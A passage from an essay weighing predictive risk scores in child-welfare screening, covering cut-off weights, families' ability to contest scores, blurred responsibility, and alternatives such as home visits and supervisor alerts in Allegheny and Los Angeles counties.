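so if *w* is 7, the agency should investigate any child whose risk is above 12.5%. This assumes that investigating a child who is in danger prevents the harm, which is often too hopeful. Removal needs a different weight, because taking a child from a safe home is much worse than visiting one. An investigator who removes children only when the risk exceeds 40% is in effect treating one missed child as equal to 1.5 needless removals.

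People understandably disagree about these weights. Wexler's organisation gives great weight to the harm of unnecessary investigations and removals. Dare and Gambrill suggest that decision-makers mistakenly regard a failure to act as less harmful than a wrongful removal, and list this among the biases that distort professional judgement. It may be a bias in some workers, but someone could also conclude, after careful thought, that the state should be especially reluctant to break up a family.

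Publicity has the opposite effect. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped design the Allegheny tool and one in Los Angeles County, told the CELCIS webinar that the Los Angeles work began after a child died and the head of the agency called her on a weekend. She added that public responses to a single tragedy are often not very thoughtful. A needless removal seldom causes such an outcry, so an agency that responds mainly to scandals will tend to set *w* too high.

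Every cut-off implies some value of *w*, whether or not anyone has discussed it. *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the Allegheny tool, argues that such design choices can function as policy decisions. Workers deciding without a score also have implicit weights, which differ between workers and which nobody writes down. If an agency publishes its cut-off and explains how many errors of each kind it expects, the public at least has something definite to argue about.

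### Questioning a decision and answering for it

At a children's hearing in Scotland, each panel member gives reasons in front of the family, who can dispute them then and there, and appeal later. A family cannot challenge a risk score computed from hundreds of records in the same way. They might show that a record was wrong, but they could not easily show that a correct record had received too much weight.

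When a worker at an American hotline screens a call, the family is not present and usually cannot question her reasons, so adding a score takes away less than it would at a hearing. Still, a family cannot challenge an algorithm it has never heard of. In Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, only two of the 13 parents interviewed in New York knew that the city's agency used algorithms.

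Dare and Gambrill also claim that models are transparent. An agency can run a model on thousands of old cases and learn how often it errs, which it cannot do with a worker's intuition. But a parent cannot learn from an overall error rate why the agency chose her family. She may not learn it from a worker's explanation either, since people may give reasons other than the ones that led to their decisions. Unlike a worker's mind, a score's formula can be inspected to see what produced the result. That requires access, however, and Virginia Eubanks complained that Allegheny had released the list of variables without their weights.

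Dare and Gambrill recommended restricting the score to trained staff who need it, so that it would not stigmatise families, and the county does not share it beyond call screening. This keeps a high score from prejudicing investigators, but it also means that parents who might want to contest the score cannot see it.

Responsibility can become unclear too. Glaberson uses the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. When an Uber test car killed someone, prosecutors charged the woman the company had hired to monitor it, although federal investigators had also found Uber's oversight ineffective. A hotline worker could end up in the same position. Allegheny's original policy was that the score should never override the worker's clinical judgement. This protected her discretion but also made her responsible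 for the decision if the score misled her.

Defenders of risk scores see human decision-makers as a safeguard, and the think tank FREOPP stresses that trained professionals should make the final decision. Human review is more than a way of assigning blame only if the worker has enough time and information to disagree with the score, and managers accept responsibility for the cut-offs and instructions they gave her.

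### Compared with what

Putnam-Hornstein told the webinar that the most important question about these tools is "compared to what". Dare and Gambrill would agree, and so should their critics. But the comparison is often with current agency practice. FREOPP asks whether workers should keep making life-and-death decisions without the full range of information and modern analytical tools, which leaves out other ways to improve their decisions. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) compares predictive models mainly with forms that workers complete by hand, which ACF calls slow, prone to human error and minimally accurate. A model could easily outperform those forms and still do less for children than hiring more investigators would.

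Glaberson asks whether agencies would do better to spend the money for a model, which she puts at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, on addressing causes such as poverty and poor housing. Her question is fair, but answering it requires evidence of what that spending would achieve, and the case for a score requires the same kind of evidence. Redden found that English councils had turned to prediction while losing about a third of their budgets. Vaithianathan, on the other side of the debate, said she would "quit today" if all the technology did was lower costs.

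Allegheny had its own promising alternative, the preliminary home visits it required for many families with young children. The developers found that screeners were more likely to screen out Black children when they had to arrange a visit, but more likely to screen them in when they did not. Dare and Gambrill took this as a sign that better information reduces disparities. The comparison is between younger and older children, so age could explain some of the difference. Even so, the finding was a reason to test more home visits alongside the score. The county instead narrowed the requirement when it launched the tool, though it encouraged staff to arrange visits at their discretion.

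Better access to records is another alternative to risk scores. Redden described a database in Manchester that gave caseworkers certain up-to-date information in a crisis, without a risk score, so they didn't have to telephone one agency after another. Vaithianathan replied that people given too much information fall back on mental shortcuts, and that a score can direct them to what matters. Putnam-Hornstein added that some workers don't want records from other services unless they also get help using them, because they could be blamed for missing something.

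Los Angeles County uses a model that checks new investigations every night and alerts supervisors to the most complex ones. A supervisor may oversee 20 to 40 investigations at once, and one told Putnam-Hornstein that it used to take 41 clicks to find the history the tool now shows in one. Putnam-Hornstein reported that deaths and near-deaths fell by more than 20% in the three offices that received the alerts, compared with 16 that did not. She did not say how the county chose the three offices or how many deaths and near-deaths there were. With so few offices, a change of management in one could affect the result.

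The alerts also combined a risk flag, an easily readable history and extra attention from a supervisor. Putnam-Hornstein credits the algorithm but emphasizes giving staff the right information at the right time more. A county could test whether the score adds anything by comparing offices that get all three with offices that get only the history and the extra supervision. The offices without the flag would need another rule for choosing which families get the supervision.
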